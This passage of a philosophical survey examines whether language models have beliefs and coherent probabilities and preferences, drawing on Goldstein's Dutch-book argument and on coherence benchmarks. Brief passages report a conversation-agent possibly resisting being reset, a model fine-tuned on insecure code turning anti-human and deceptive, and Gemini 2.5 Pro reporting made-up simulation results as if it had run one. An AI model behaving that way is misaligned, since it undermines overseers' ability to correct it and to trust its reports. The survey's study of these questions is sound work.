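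As a remedy, they propose training models from scratch on partly artificial text with a known amount of contradiction. In an experiment of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in the text. They take this result as broadly favourable to the view that rational norms influence models. But one would expect the same result from a model that was only predicting text, and by their own argument such a model is usually under no norm of coherence.

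It also seems wrong to excuse a model's contradictions because they come from its training text. A child whose parents contradict each other may grow up with contradictory beliefs. Her upbringing explains those beliefs, but she still ought to give one of them up. If fine-tuning does give a model's states the function of being true, the same holds for the model.

### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

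Hofweber and colleagues first establish that something has beliefs and then ask whether it is rational. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett thought that the two questions could not be taken in that order. Suppose a traveller hears someone say "zog" whenever it is sunny, and sees him leave his umbrella at home each time. She could translate "zog" as "it's raining" and conclude that he is always wrong about the weather and doesn't mind getting wet. A more sensible translation is "it's sunny". Davidson generalised this into a principle of charity, writing that making sense of other people "requires us to find a great deal of reason and truth in them" (quoted in Ludwig, *Rationality, Language, and the Principle of Charity*).

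In Dennett's version, we take the "intentional stance" towards something when we predict what it will do by assuming that it is rational and has certain beliefs and desires. If the predictions work well enough, it has those beliefs and desires, and no further fact about its insides is needed. This view is called interpretationism. Robert Stalnaker's definitions, which Goldstein and Levinstein quote, show why belief and desire have to come together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. An observer can infer from a woman's umbrella that she expects rain only if he assumes that she wants to stay dry.

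On this view, a believer can be irrational in some respects but not in all, because something whose behaviour fitted no set of beliefs and desires would have none, and would be arational.

Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang use a similar idea to argue that language models don't think. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, set out their argument:

1. If language models think, they are rational.
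2. If language models think, they are not rational.
3. Therefore, language models do not think.

Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, meaning that the premises support the conclusions. They defend the first premise of their argument by saying that if someone's beliefs never supported one another, it would be better to conclude that she wasn't a thinker. They defend the second by saying that a model's premises would be about words. The fact that "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is" does not show that Paris is the capital of France, and a model that inferred the second from the first would be making a bad inference every time. The Othello network counts against the second premise of their argument, since it learned only from lists of moves and came to represent the board.

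Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise instead. They argue that to be irrational is to make incorrect inferences, that an incorrect inference is still an inference, and that making inferences is a way of thinking, so anything irrational thinks. An interpretationist can accept this. A teacher marking mathematics homework recognises a pupil's mistake as a bad inference because so much else that the pupil writes makes sense. The argument does not show that something could make only bad inferences.

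### Is the behaviour orderly enough?

Whether models have beliefs by the interpretationist standard therefore depends on how well attributing beliefs to them predicts what they do. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence for internal representations is strong but the question of whether models have beliefs and desires is still open. One reason to attribute both is that a coding agent can break a task into parts, write a plan, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that the agent wants to satisfy the user and believes that a certain file contains the bug.

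They also give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goal, many agents remember nothing from one session to the next, and what looks like a single set of goals may be a patchwork left by different stages of training. The first reason seems weak, because a builder who follows an architect's plan still has goals of his own.

Their most serious worry is instability. A small change in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's behaviour, which makes it hard to see its outputs as means to one goal. They suggest two replies. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs. The second is that the model has a constant goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people to achieve it. Its inconsistency would then be evidence that it lies, not that it lacks beliefs. The second reply needs independent evidence of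 which answers please which users. Without it, a wish to please could explain any answer, just as a utility function over outcomes described in enough detail can fit any behaviour.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, based an experiment on the interpretationist standard. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, games of Werewolf seen from an ordinary player's position, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case, they asked for three estimates of how likely something was and 13 decisions that depended on that likelihood.

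Many of the decisions were the same problem in different words. One version was an instruction to act if the chance of disease was above one in three. Another was a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. A third penalised a missed case twice as heavily as a false alarm. An agent that maximises expected points should act on the same patients in all three versions.

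Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, underlay all 16 outputs. The higher the number, the more likely the model should be to act. They inferred the number from some of a model's outputs and used it to predict the others. Their main score measures how often the predictions correctly order two cases in which the model responded differently. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95. Their behaviour stayed predictable when the test used a form of decision, or a whole subject area, that was left out when fitting the predictions. Less capable models were much less predictable, and often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the decision was a bet.

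These results weaken the worry about instability for the best models, in which the effects of wording had largely disappeared. They also suggest that the probabilities these models state are a good guide to their credences, since a single request for a numerical probability captured over 90 per cent of what all the other outputs together revealed about their decisions. However, the evidence covers only one-off decisions about yes-or-no questions, and none of the tasks gave the model a reason to lie.

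A sceptic can also object that the standard is too low. A hospital risk calculator that computed one score per patient and compared it with whatever threshold it received would pass the kidney test perfectly. Smolin and Wilder say that someone could accept all their findings and still deny that models have beliefs. An interpretationist may reply that belief comes in degrees. Goldstein and Levinstein say that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some conditions for representation to some degree, but that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

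### Mistakes that are not irrational

A system that is mostly predictable from its beliefs will still do some things that make no sense. Anthropologists faced this problem long before computer scientists did, when they met practices in other cultures that looked irrational. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (Browning and Theunissen, 2026) argues that the pragmatic and pluralist methods social scientists developed for such cases also suit language models. These methods help an observer decide when it is right to call strange behaviour irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

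According to Millière and Buckner, models that could solve advanced mathematical problems have failed on variations of the question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Suppose a model says that *two* kilograms of feathers weigh the same as one kilogram of metal. If we explained this answer by a belief, we would have to say the model thinks two equals one, which conflicts with nearly everything else it does with numbers. More plausibly, the familiar wording triggered the familiar answer. That explains what caused the answer without giving a reason for it, as we might explain a slip of the tongue.

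An observer can test the two explanations by rewording the question so that it no longer resembles the riddle. If the mistake disappears, the original wording probably caused it. If the model still makes the mistake, and also charges the same postage for both parcels, it becomes more reasonable to say that the model has a false belief about their weight.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that all of a model's thinking, if it thinks at all, is of the kind that the riddle triggers. Hearing "salt" makes people think of pepper, though salt is no evidence of pepper. This step is an association, which is arational because it isn't the kind of thing that reasons could support. They distinguish associations from inferences by what can change them. Evidence or argument can change an inference, but only non-rational methods can change an association, and they claim that only such methods can change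 any transition a model makes. If so, models could have minds and still be arational.

Experiments inside networks suggest that this is too sweeping. Unlike an association, which depends on the particular things it connects, an inference follows a rule that applies whatever the subject. Millière and Buckner describe a small network trained on chains of assignments such as "*a* is *b*, *b* is 7, what is *a*?" It relied on shallow shortcuts early in training but later learned a general procedure that worked whatever the letters and numbers were. Larger models trained on ordinary text also seem to have general mechanisms for simple logical arguments, but what they have learned about the world can override these mechanisms when a valid argument has an unbelievable conclusion. People have the same weakness, and we don't take it to show that they only associate.

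### Refusing the vocabulary

Some critics think the question of belief should not have arisen. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warns that words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human than they are. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he accepts that it is natural to say that ChatGPT "thinks you wrote a paper I've never heard of", and he connects this way of talking with Dennett's intentional stance. But he denies that a chatbot has beliefs in the full sense of the word, even if it converses as well as a person.

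Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take the opposite view, as Millière and Buckner report. They argue that people mean it literally when they say ChatGPT answers questions. Answering a question makes sense only as the act of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who grants that models answer questions should grant that they have both. Shanahan could reply that people also say search engines answer questions.

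The dispute over whether models have beliefs bears on whether they can give reasons. Paul Boghossian holds that to infer something, one must take one's premises to support one's conclusion. If inference in this sense requires beliefs and a model has none, it can write "because" without drawing any conclusion from what follows the word. Other philosophers think this requirement is too strict, since it would also rule out reasoning in animals. Cameron Buckner describes lions that do not normally hunt giraffes but have learned to attack one stuck in a sandy riverbed, where it cannot kick. He counts their judgement as a simple inference, though a lion presumably has no view about whether its premises support its conclusion.

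## Is it the model, the conversation or the character that should be rational?

If Ravi says at breakfast that all taxes are illegitimate and at dinner that income tax is legitimate, he ought to give up one of these claims unless he has changed his mind, because he is the same person and remembers what he said at breakfast. If his brother had made the second claim, the two of them would merely disagree. Standards of coherence apply to the attitudes of a single subject, and with people it is usually obvious who that is.

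A language model can make two inconsistent remarks to different users in the same minute. The same network produces both remarks with the same weights (the numbers that training sets), but neither conversation has access to the other. A tester who calls the model incoherent assumes that the two conversations belong to one subject.

### Goldstein's Dutch book

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), the philosopher Simon Goldstein begins with the weights as the subject and argues that their answers are bound to conflict. His argument covers any system that assigns probabilities to possible replies and uses them to choose one, whether by sampling or by always picking the most probable reply (greedy selection).

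He assumes that an ideally rational model's token probabilities reflect the meaning of the text, so if it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 after "Is A true?", it should give "no" a probability of 0.7 after "Is A not true?" Some real models have failed badly at this. For example, a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" could not say who the first woman in space was. He also assumes that the model is uncertain how to answer questions about likelihoods and preferences, so it spreads its probability over several replies.

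Suppose that A and B exclude each other, and that the model divides its probability among three hypotheses about how likely they are.

| Hypothesis | Model's probability for it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |

Each hypothesis is coherent. In one conversation, a user asks how likely A is, and the most probable reply is "30%", with a probability of 0.4. In another, a user asks about B and gets "40%". In a third, a user asks about "A or B". Hypotheses 2 and 3 both give 30% here, so that reply has a probability of 0.6 and is the one the user gets. Across the three conversations, the model has given "A or B" a lower probability than B alone.

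If the model prices $100 bets in the same way, it will buy a bet on A for $30, buy a bet on B for $40 and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30, which leaves it $40 down. If A or B happens, it collects $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another. If neither happens, no bet pays. It loses $40 in every case, so the three bets are a Dutch book.

A person with the same uncertainty would average across the hypotheses, so her credence in A would be 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.21. Her credence in B would be 0.25, and her credence in "A or B" would be 0.46, the sum of the two. Averages of coherent probabilities are coherent, but the most popular answer to each question may come from a different hypothesis, so those answers may not be coherent together.

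### Goldstein's money pump

The second case concerns preferences. The model is unsure how to rank three options, and gives a probability of 0.4 to the order A, B, C (best first) and 0.2 each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. Asked in separate conversations to choose between two options at a time, it picks as follows:

- A over B, because the orders that put A higher have a total probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.
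- B over C, for which the total is also 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.
- C over A, because the last three orders put C higher, and 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6.

This cycle exposes the model to a money pump. The cycle arises because the model decides between each pair of options by majority vote, as the board of Alice, Bob and Carol does.

A model can spread its probability over every possible order without producing such a cycle, although Goldstein thinks a cycle is guaranteed once the probability is spread over enough orders. Suppose the model gives 0.3 to A, B, C; 0.2 each to A, C, B and to B, A, C; and 0.1 to each of the other three. Then A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, B beats C by the same margin, and A beats C by 0.7 to 0.3, so there is no cycle. A model that samples its replies is easier to exploit, since it may pay to exchange A for B today and pay to change back tomorrow. The "never" in Goldstein's title therefore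 holds only if the model picks its answers directly from its uncertainty, and either that uncertainty has a pattern that produces a cycle or the model samples.

### Can a model average too?

A model could avoid the Dutch book by answering 21%, 25% and 46%, as the person does. Goldstein considers a network that averages the hypotheses in its earlier layers and assigns nearly all its probability to the resulting answer before it replies. He objects that training discourages this, because text about likelihoods varies as much as other text, so a good predictor has to spread its probability over several possible answers.

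This is a fair description of pre-training, but fine-tuning can reward something else. If engineers grade a model's forecasts by their Brier score, 21% has the best expected score of any answer about A, so training pushes the model towards that answer. Andrews cites work by Chandak and colleagues in which training models on the outcomes of forecasts made them less exploitable, even though they weren't trained to be consistent.

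A model can also calculate before it answers. Several replies may be possible when it starts writing, but once it has written out the three hypotheses, their weights and "0.12 + 0.03 + 0.06 =", only one continuation is at all likely. The program still picks probable tokens, but the calculation has changed which tokens are probable. Tak and colleagues, whom Andrews also cites, found that models that used additional reasoning tokens obeyed von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms substantially better. Calculation doesn't guarantee coherence, since the model may think of different hypotheses in different conversations.

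Another option is to give up the assumption about meaning. Developers could build the model to answer "no" to "A or B" whenever it has answered "no" to A and to B, however likely "A or B" is. Goldstein points out that the model would then predict text less accurately, because people who accept A usually accept "A or B" too.

The network might have coherent credences that don't show in its answers. Goldstein replies that these would not combine with desires to guide action, as beliefs do, because a language model selects replies for being probable, not for being valuable. He grants that a network could compute values internally and set its token probabilities to match. But if an inner credence of 0.21 controlled the answer about A, most of the probability would go to "21%" and the conflict would disappear. If the model still answers 30%, 40% and 30%, its inner credences are not guiding those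 answers, and anyone who wants to call them beliefs has to find something else they guide.

### Answers that stay in view

All of these cases put each question in a fresh conversation. When the questions come one after another in the same conversation, the model can see that it has said 30% for A and 40% for B, and a capable model will then say 70% for "A or B". Goldstein accepts that nothing in principle prevents coherence here. He distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of the context, which begins with a conversation and ends when that conversation is replaced.

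Coherence is easy for the agent of the context to achieve. Its 70% fits its earlier answers, but the average of the hypotheses is 46%. The order of the questions also matters. If the user starts with "A or B", the model says 30%, which only hypotheses 2 and 3 allow, so it will go on to put A at 10% or 20% instead of 30%. Each conversation is structurally rational, but the model's opinion of A depends on which question came first, even though the order has nothing to do with the evidence.

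Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which a person sticks to her earlier choices even when her present preferences conflict with them. It is uncertain whether she has coherent preferences or incoherent ones that her earlier choices constrain.

He also concludes that people might control a hostile AI by offering it losing trades in one fresh conversation after another until it ran out of resources. This plan would fail against a system that kept a record of its trades and read it at the start of each conversation. He adds that the agent of a long conversation might resist being reset, because a successor with the same weights could develop different goals.

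### Weights, hardware and conversations

Philosophers who ask where a language model's mind would be, if it had one, have mostly rejected the weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report two of the usual objections: the weights stay the same while a conversation develops, and they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one computer may work on many conversations at once, and a single conversation may pass between servers in New York, Texas and California.

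The remaining candidate is the conversation. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents" tied to the memory of a conversation. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* illustrates his view with the example of a shopping cart on a retailer's website. Different computers around the world may store the cart at different times, but the customer deals with one lasting object.

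Jonathan Birch objects that little connects one step of a conversation to the next except the transcript, so the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also stores the results of its processing at each token and draws on them later. In one experiment, a Claude model had to write a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model had written the first word of the new line. This stored activity worked rather like an intention, and the line ended in "a starving rabbit".

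If the service switched to another model after the words "His hunger", the second model would receive the text but not the first model's plan for the line, and might end it with "habit". Chalmers would say that one subject continues through the switch, while Beckmann and Butlin would count two. Whether the second model is coherent depends heavily on what information it has. If it continues in the same voice, it can fairly be held to claims in the transcript. But it never had the first model's plan, so choosing a different ending would not count as abandoning that plan.

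### The character

Within a conversation, a model usually speaks as a character, such as a helpful assistant. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the model to an improvising actor. They call the underlying system a simulator and hold that it has no beliefs or goals of its own, though the characters it plays can appear to have both. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly connects our dealings with chatbots to make-believe.

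Shanahan and colleagues add that a model need not have settled on one character. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object and then tries to guess the object by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. It had not chosen an object at the start, although it could have done so by writing one down in a hidden note. The rhyming experiment shows that models do sometimes settle on a word in advance without writing it down, so it takes an experiment in each case to find out how far a model has committed itself.

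Their paper concerned models before fine-tuning. Later experiments suggest that some characters are more stable than an improvised role. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Gilg and colleagues found a pattern of activity that tracks how much a model likes a task. When the model speaks as its usual assistant, the pattern is strong for creative writing and weak for composing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when the model takes on an "evil" persona. Lampinen and colleagues found that an internal signal for whether a claim is true also varies with the persona. If these signals are anything like preferences and beliefs, they belong to the persona rather than to the weights as a whole.

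Other roles change the model less. Sturgeon and colleagues found that when models convincingly played historical figures, the models' internal signals for truth stayed largely the same. A model playing Charles Darwin in this way is like an actor playing Hamlet, so the opinions it voices as Darwin should not be treated as contradicting the assistant's.

Personas can also change during a conversation. Some users have coaxed models into presenting themselves as conscious beings, and Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on one such conversation. Without changing the text, they altered the stored activity at the model's own earlier replies to make it more typical of the assistant. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. The persona's persistence therefore depended partly on what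 the network had stored, and not only on the text.

If the assistant says one thing and the persona that replaces it says the opposite, there may be one incoherent subject or two that disagree. Beckmann and Butlin compare the change to that of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character altered after an iron rod went through his head. The comparison supports counting one subject, because people still regard Gage as one man, and he kept his memories, just as the later persona keeps access to the whole conversation. The argument for two is that only a persona has settled values that an observer can use to predict what it will do. Beckmann and Butlin leave the choice open and add a third candidate, a persona that exists across all the conversations in which the same model takes it on.

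*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) resists this last proposal. It treats characters stored in the weights as potential minds that become actual only in a conversation. That seems right at least for coherence, because a network does not contradict itself by being able to play both an astrologer and an astronomer.

Andrews offers testers a workable rule, which is to assign one role, such as a weather forecaster, to a whole batch of questions and demand coherence only within that batch. Different roles may properly have different preferences, but a forecaster and an economist with the same evidence about tomorrow's rain have no evident reason to disagree about it. Fixing the role also doesn't remove the uncertainty in Goldstein's cases, and it can make a model less coherent. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which telling models to be, for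 instance, a biotechnology expert or an economist substantially reduced their compliance with the axiom for consistent purchases. To find out whether the role itself is stable, testers should ask the questions in separate conversations, because a model that can see its earlier answers may only be matching them.

### Is a prompt evidence?

Rationality also governs how beliefs change. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber and his co-authors doubt that current models are required to follow Bayes' theorem, because these models don't perceive the world, so it is unclear what their evidence would be.

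They allow, however, that people get evidence from what others tell them, and a prompt can contain testimony. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It says the champions are France, who won in 2018. The answer is false but may be reasonable given the evidence the model had. If a user then gives it a reliable report of the 2022 final and it still answers "France", it has ignored evidence in much the way a person might.

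Much of what appears in a prompt is not evidence. "You are a pirate" assigns the model a role but gives it no reason to believe anything about ships. "The Earth is flat" may be a user's sincere claim or the first line of a story, and a model that responds the same way in both cases fails to distinguish a claim from a request to pretend.

The model's own answers are the oddest case. Suppose an expert rules out hypothesis 1 in Goldstein's example. A person who hears this should divide her credence equally between the other two hypotheses, which puts "A or B" at 30% and A at 15%. A model that says 30% for "A or B" and then sticks to the hypotheses that fit that answer will behave as if it had heard from the expert, even though it has learned nothing about A and has only kept to a commitment it made by writing down a number.

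### Learning or alteration?

Engineers can also change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it or by editing its weights directly. Hofweber and colleagues regard both as alterations from outside, which can't be judged as rational or irrational revisions of belief. But the model's beliefs should still be coherent after the change. If engineers edit a model to believe that Melbourne is older than Sydney, it should not go on believing that Sydney came first.

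Retraining can't be ruled out as a rational change of belief just because its cause is external, since a teacher is an external cause too. A pupil who reads a history book changes her mind because the book gives her reason to, whereas a blow to the head could leave her with the same belief for no reason. Fine-tuning a model on a history book might resemble either case, depending on whether the change in the weights is in line with what the book supports.

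In a well-known experiment that Beckmann and Butlin describe, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave anti-human, violent or deceptive answers to half of the questions in an evaluation, while models trained on secure code gave none. The leading explanation is that training shifted the model towards a malicious persona it could already produce. The shift makes some sense as a prediction about whose text comes next, because insecure code may be a clue to the sort of character who would write it. But insecure code is no reason to hold anti-human views, so as a change in the assistant's opinions, it is closer to the effect of a blow on the head.

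### What copies owe each other

Thousands of conversations with the same model can run at once. Suppose one user credibly tells a copy that an election has been called off, and another credibly tells a second copy that it is going ahead. On the view that one persona exists across all its conversations, a single mind believes both. Beckmann and Butlin find this less strange than it sounds, because different experiences can lead copies to believe different things in different conversations, just as they can lead a person to believe different things at different times.

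Copies of a model that have different evidence therefore don't have to agree. If they share what they have heard, any copy that receives both reports in its conversation has to reconcile them. Disagreement is harder to justify between two copies with the same instructions and evidence, since their answers differ only because of random sampling. Both answers may still be reasonable if the evidence permits a range of opinions, just as two jurors who hear the same case can reasonably differ slightly in their confidence.

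The copies' independence does not protect an owner whose money they share. In Goldstein's example, one copy can buy the bet on A, another can buy the bet on B, and a third can sell the bet on "A or B". Each price may be defensible alone, but the account still ends up $40 short. A bank whose clerks quote inconsistent prices has the same problem, whether or not anyone thinks of the bank as a mind, and can solve it by giving all the clerks one price list.

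## How coherent are language models when tested?

Goldstein's Dutch book is an invented example, but Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books against real models in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They started with 30 forecasting questions, such as whether a new Spider-Man film will score at least 95 per cent on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and added related questions to each to make 30 sets. Ten sets tested whether a model gives an event the same probability however the question describes it. Ten tested whether its probabilities for all the possible outcomes add up to 1. The other ten tested whether it gives a broad event at least as high a probability as a narrower one. For example, any film that scores at least 95 per cent also scores at least 90 per cent, so scoring at least 90 per cent can't be less likely.

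When each question came in a separate conversation, more than half of the question sets allowed a Dutch book for nearly every combination of model and rule. When the questions in a set shared one conversation, the share fell to 10 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules to answers they could see, much as Goldstein predicted.

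This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single degree of belief predicts most of what a capable model decides, because a Dutch book requires only a slight mismatch between probabilities. A model that gives rain 62 per cent and no rain 40 per cent is open to one because the two sum to more than 100 per cent, but either figure would still be a good guide to whether the model will recommend an umbrella.

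### Chances of success and failure

In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) gave 16 models 60 short scenarios about a person attempting something, such as passing an exam. They asked how likely the person was to succeed and, separately, how likely the person was to fail. The two answers should add up to 100 per cent. The average total was too high for 14 of the models, by between 4.2 and 16.6 percentage points, and too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 5.1 and 7.7 points respectively. The mismatch disappeared when the scenario stated the probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25 per cent.

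Cho and Koshiyama call it optimism when a model's estimates for success and failure total more than 100 per cent, and pessimism when they total less, but the total alone cannot show either. A model that puts success at 60 per cent and failure at 50 has the same total as one that puts success at 50 and failure at 60, though the second is more pessimistic. GPT-5.4-mini's answers averaged about 57 per cent for success and 56 for failure. They are incoherent whatever the cause, because they total more than 100, but the model seems to have raised its estimate of whichever outcome the question mentioned.

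Five of the models also took two other tests. They rarely made the mistake of rating two things as more likely to be true together than one of them alone, doing so in 0 to 10 per cent of cases. They did much worse when the evidence for an outcome grew stronger step by step, with their estimates moving the wrong way in 27 to 47 per cent of cases.

These shifts in the wrong direction are a different kind of failure. A model that lowers its estimate of a founder's chance of success as the founder's experience grows may be structurally rational while responding badly to its evidence. The laws of probability do not determine whether a founder with ten years' experience is more likely to succeed than one with five. That judgement depends on knowing that experience usually helps.

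### Updating on evidence

Bayes' theorem determines exactly how much an estimate should change when the relevant probabilities are given. Suppose a protein is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, and a test is positive for 80 per cent of class A and 20 per cent of class B. One positive result should raise the probability of class A from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second, independent one to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94.

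Filbry and colleagues built a harder version of this problem, with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. A model had to choose experiments and update its probabilities after each result. They invented the classes and their properties for each world, so no model could have read the answers during training. Without written reasoning, all five models they tested updated badly. By the end, the models gave the correct class a probability that was, on average, at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent's.

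The three models that could reason before answering came close to the exact answers when they did so, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent throughout. But some worlds had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, then reported made-up results as if it had run one. Once it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These experiments show that a model can do Bayesian updating when the prompt gives it every probability it needs. Evidence outside the laboratory seldom comes with those numbers. In a second experiment, based on the game Twenty Questions, the models had to estimate the probabilities themselves. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave for various animals with those implied by its own judgements about single questions. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

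*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* tests whether statistical models other than language models meet the requirement that present forecasts match expected future ones. TabPFN, a neural network that makes predictions from tables of data, was the most accurate method on seven of eight datasets. On the five that involved sorting items into categories, it was at least ten times as incoherent as an older approximation that was generally less accurate. Good forecasts therefore don't guarantee coherent updating. The paper also cites 2024 work in which Falck and colleagues found violations of the same requirement in language models.

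Training can reduce these failures. Andrews reports that Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to bring their present and expected future forecasts closer together. A model that never changed its forecasts would meet that requirement perfectly, so such training must also reward accuracy. Andrews also cites Qiu and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models to copy the predictions of a Bayesian program. The models became much better at updating, and the improvement carried over to new tasks.

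### Preferences

Goldstein's money pump assumes that a model has several conflicting rankings, each of them internally consistent. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real models' choices have this structure.

The researchers asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical safety, which makes 21 pairs of principles. They repeated the pairs at six levels of severity and in both orders, so each model produced 12 sets of 21 choices. They turned reasoning off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model.

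In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the principles matched the model's more probable answer for every pair. Coin tosses would produce such a set only about once in 400 attempts, so the models were far from random. But they were not very decisive. When every answer had to have a probability of at least 0.9, only 8 sets still fitted a ranking, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

A mixture of consistent rankings, as in Goldstein's example, also limits which choice probabilities are possible. Suppose a model puts X above Y with 90% probability, and Y above Z with 90% probability. At most 10% of the mixture can rank Y above X, and at most 10% can rank Z above Y, so at least 80% must rank X above Z. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed the test for a mixture. In the other 47, uncertainty about which ranking is right cannot explain the model's choices.

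Changing which wrong was presented first altered the ranking, or the pattern of inconsistencies, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one, Grok 4.1 ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs under one order and the second least bad under the other. The order of the options also affects people's moral judgements, though it is no reason to change them.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom. For three of those four, the ranking matched none of the individual sets. Suppose a model answers that theft is worse than lying with a probability of 0.9 when theft comes first and 0.3 when it comes second. The average is 0.6, which suggests a weak tendency to rank theft as worse. A researcher may want that average because it removes the effect of position.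 But a user asks the question in only one order, and if theft comes second, the answer will probably be that lying is worse.

Choices about money are more orderly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models choose between investments, again without reasoning. Each investment had an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the returns vary. No model favoured an investment that had both a lower return and a higher risk. Preferences were transitive in 86 per cent of the chains tested for Claude 4.5 Haiku and in at least 95 per cent for every other model.

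These rates come from averages over both orders of the options, and the order had a strong effect. When the two investments were identical, nine of the models put at least 95 per cent of their probability, on average, on one of the two labels. This does no harm when the options are the same, but it could decide the choice when they are merely close.

Andrews reports that in 2023 Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to spend and found average scores above 0.997 on Afriat's index of consistency, where 1 is the maximum. People in comparable experiments scored lower. However, each problem involved only two goods and the model was given relatively few budgets, so there were few opportunities for its choices to conflict.

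### Are larger models more coherent?

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected models' choices across many scenarios and tested whether a single utility function could describe those choices. They concluded that models form more coherent values as they become more capable. Wasson and colleagues' objection to averaging applies to any study that pools a model's answers before fitting a utility function.

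Buchanan and Foster's results also complicate the conclusion. They added a third investment that was plainly worse than the other two and checked whether it affected the choice between those two. This tests what economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom for lotteries. A score of 1 means the odds between the original investments stayed the same, and 0.5 means they changed by a factor of three.

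| Model | Consistent chains of preference | Unaffected by a worse third option |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion parameters | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 |

The larger model in each pair ranked investments at least as consistently, but the irrelevant option affected it more. The scoring may partly explain this larger effect. The larger Llama and Qwen models were more decisive, meaning that the same difference in value between two investments moved their odds further, so they would lose more points for a small change in how they valued an investment. That can't explain the result for GPT-4o, which was no more decisive than GPT-4o mini. In any case, a change in the odds reverses a model's choice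 only if the model valued the two original investments almost equally.

Larger models don't consistently give more coherent probabilities either. In OptimismBench, the larger OpenAI and Google models gave probabilities that added up to closer to 100 per cent than those from the same companies' smaller models. The larger Mistral and Anthropic models were further off than their smaller counterparts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's total was 7.7 points below 100, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5's was 6.1 points above.

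Fine-tuning often mattered more. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after fine-tuning. It took Qwen3-14B from 16.1 points above 100 to 0.1 below, which is almost perfect. But it took Qwen3-4B, which had been nearly coherent on average, from 0.4 above to 15.5 below. All four Llama models rose by 15 to 41 points.

### Does reasoning make models more coherent?

The evidence that reasoning makes models more coherent is stronger than the evidence that size does. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested several families of models on all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that reasoning helps models to obey them.

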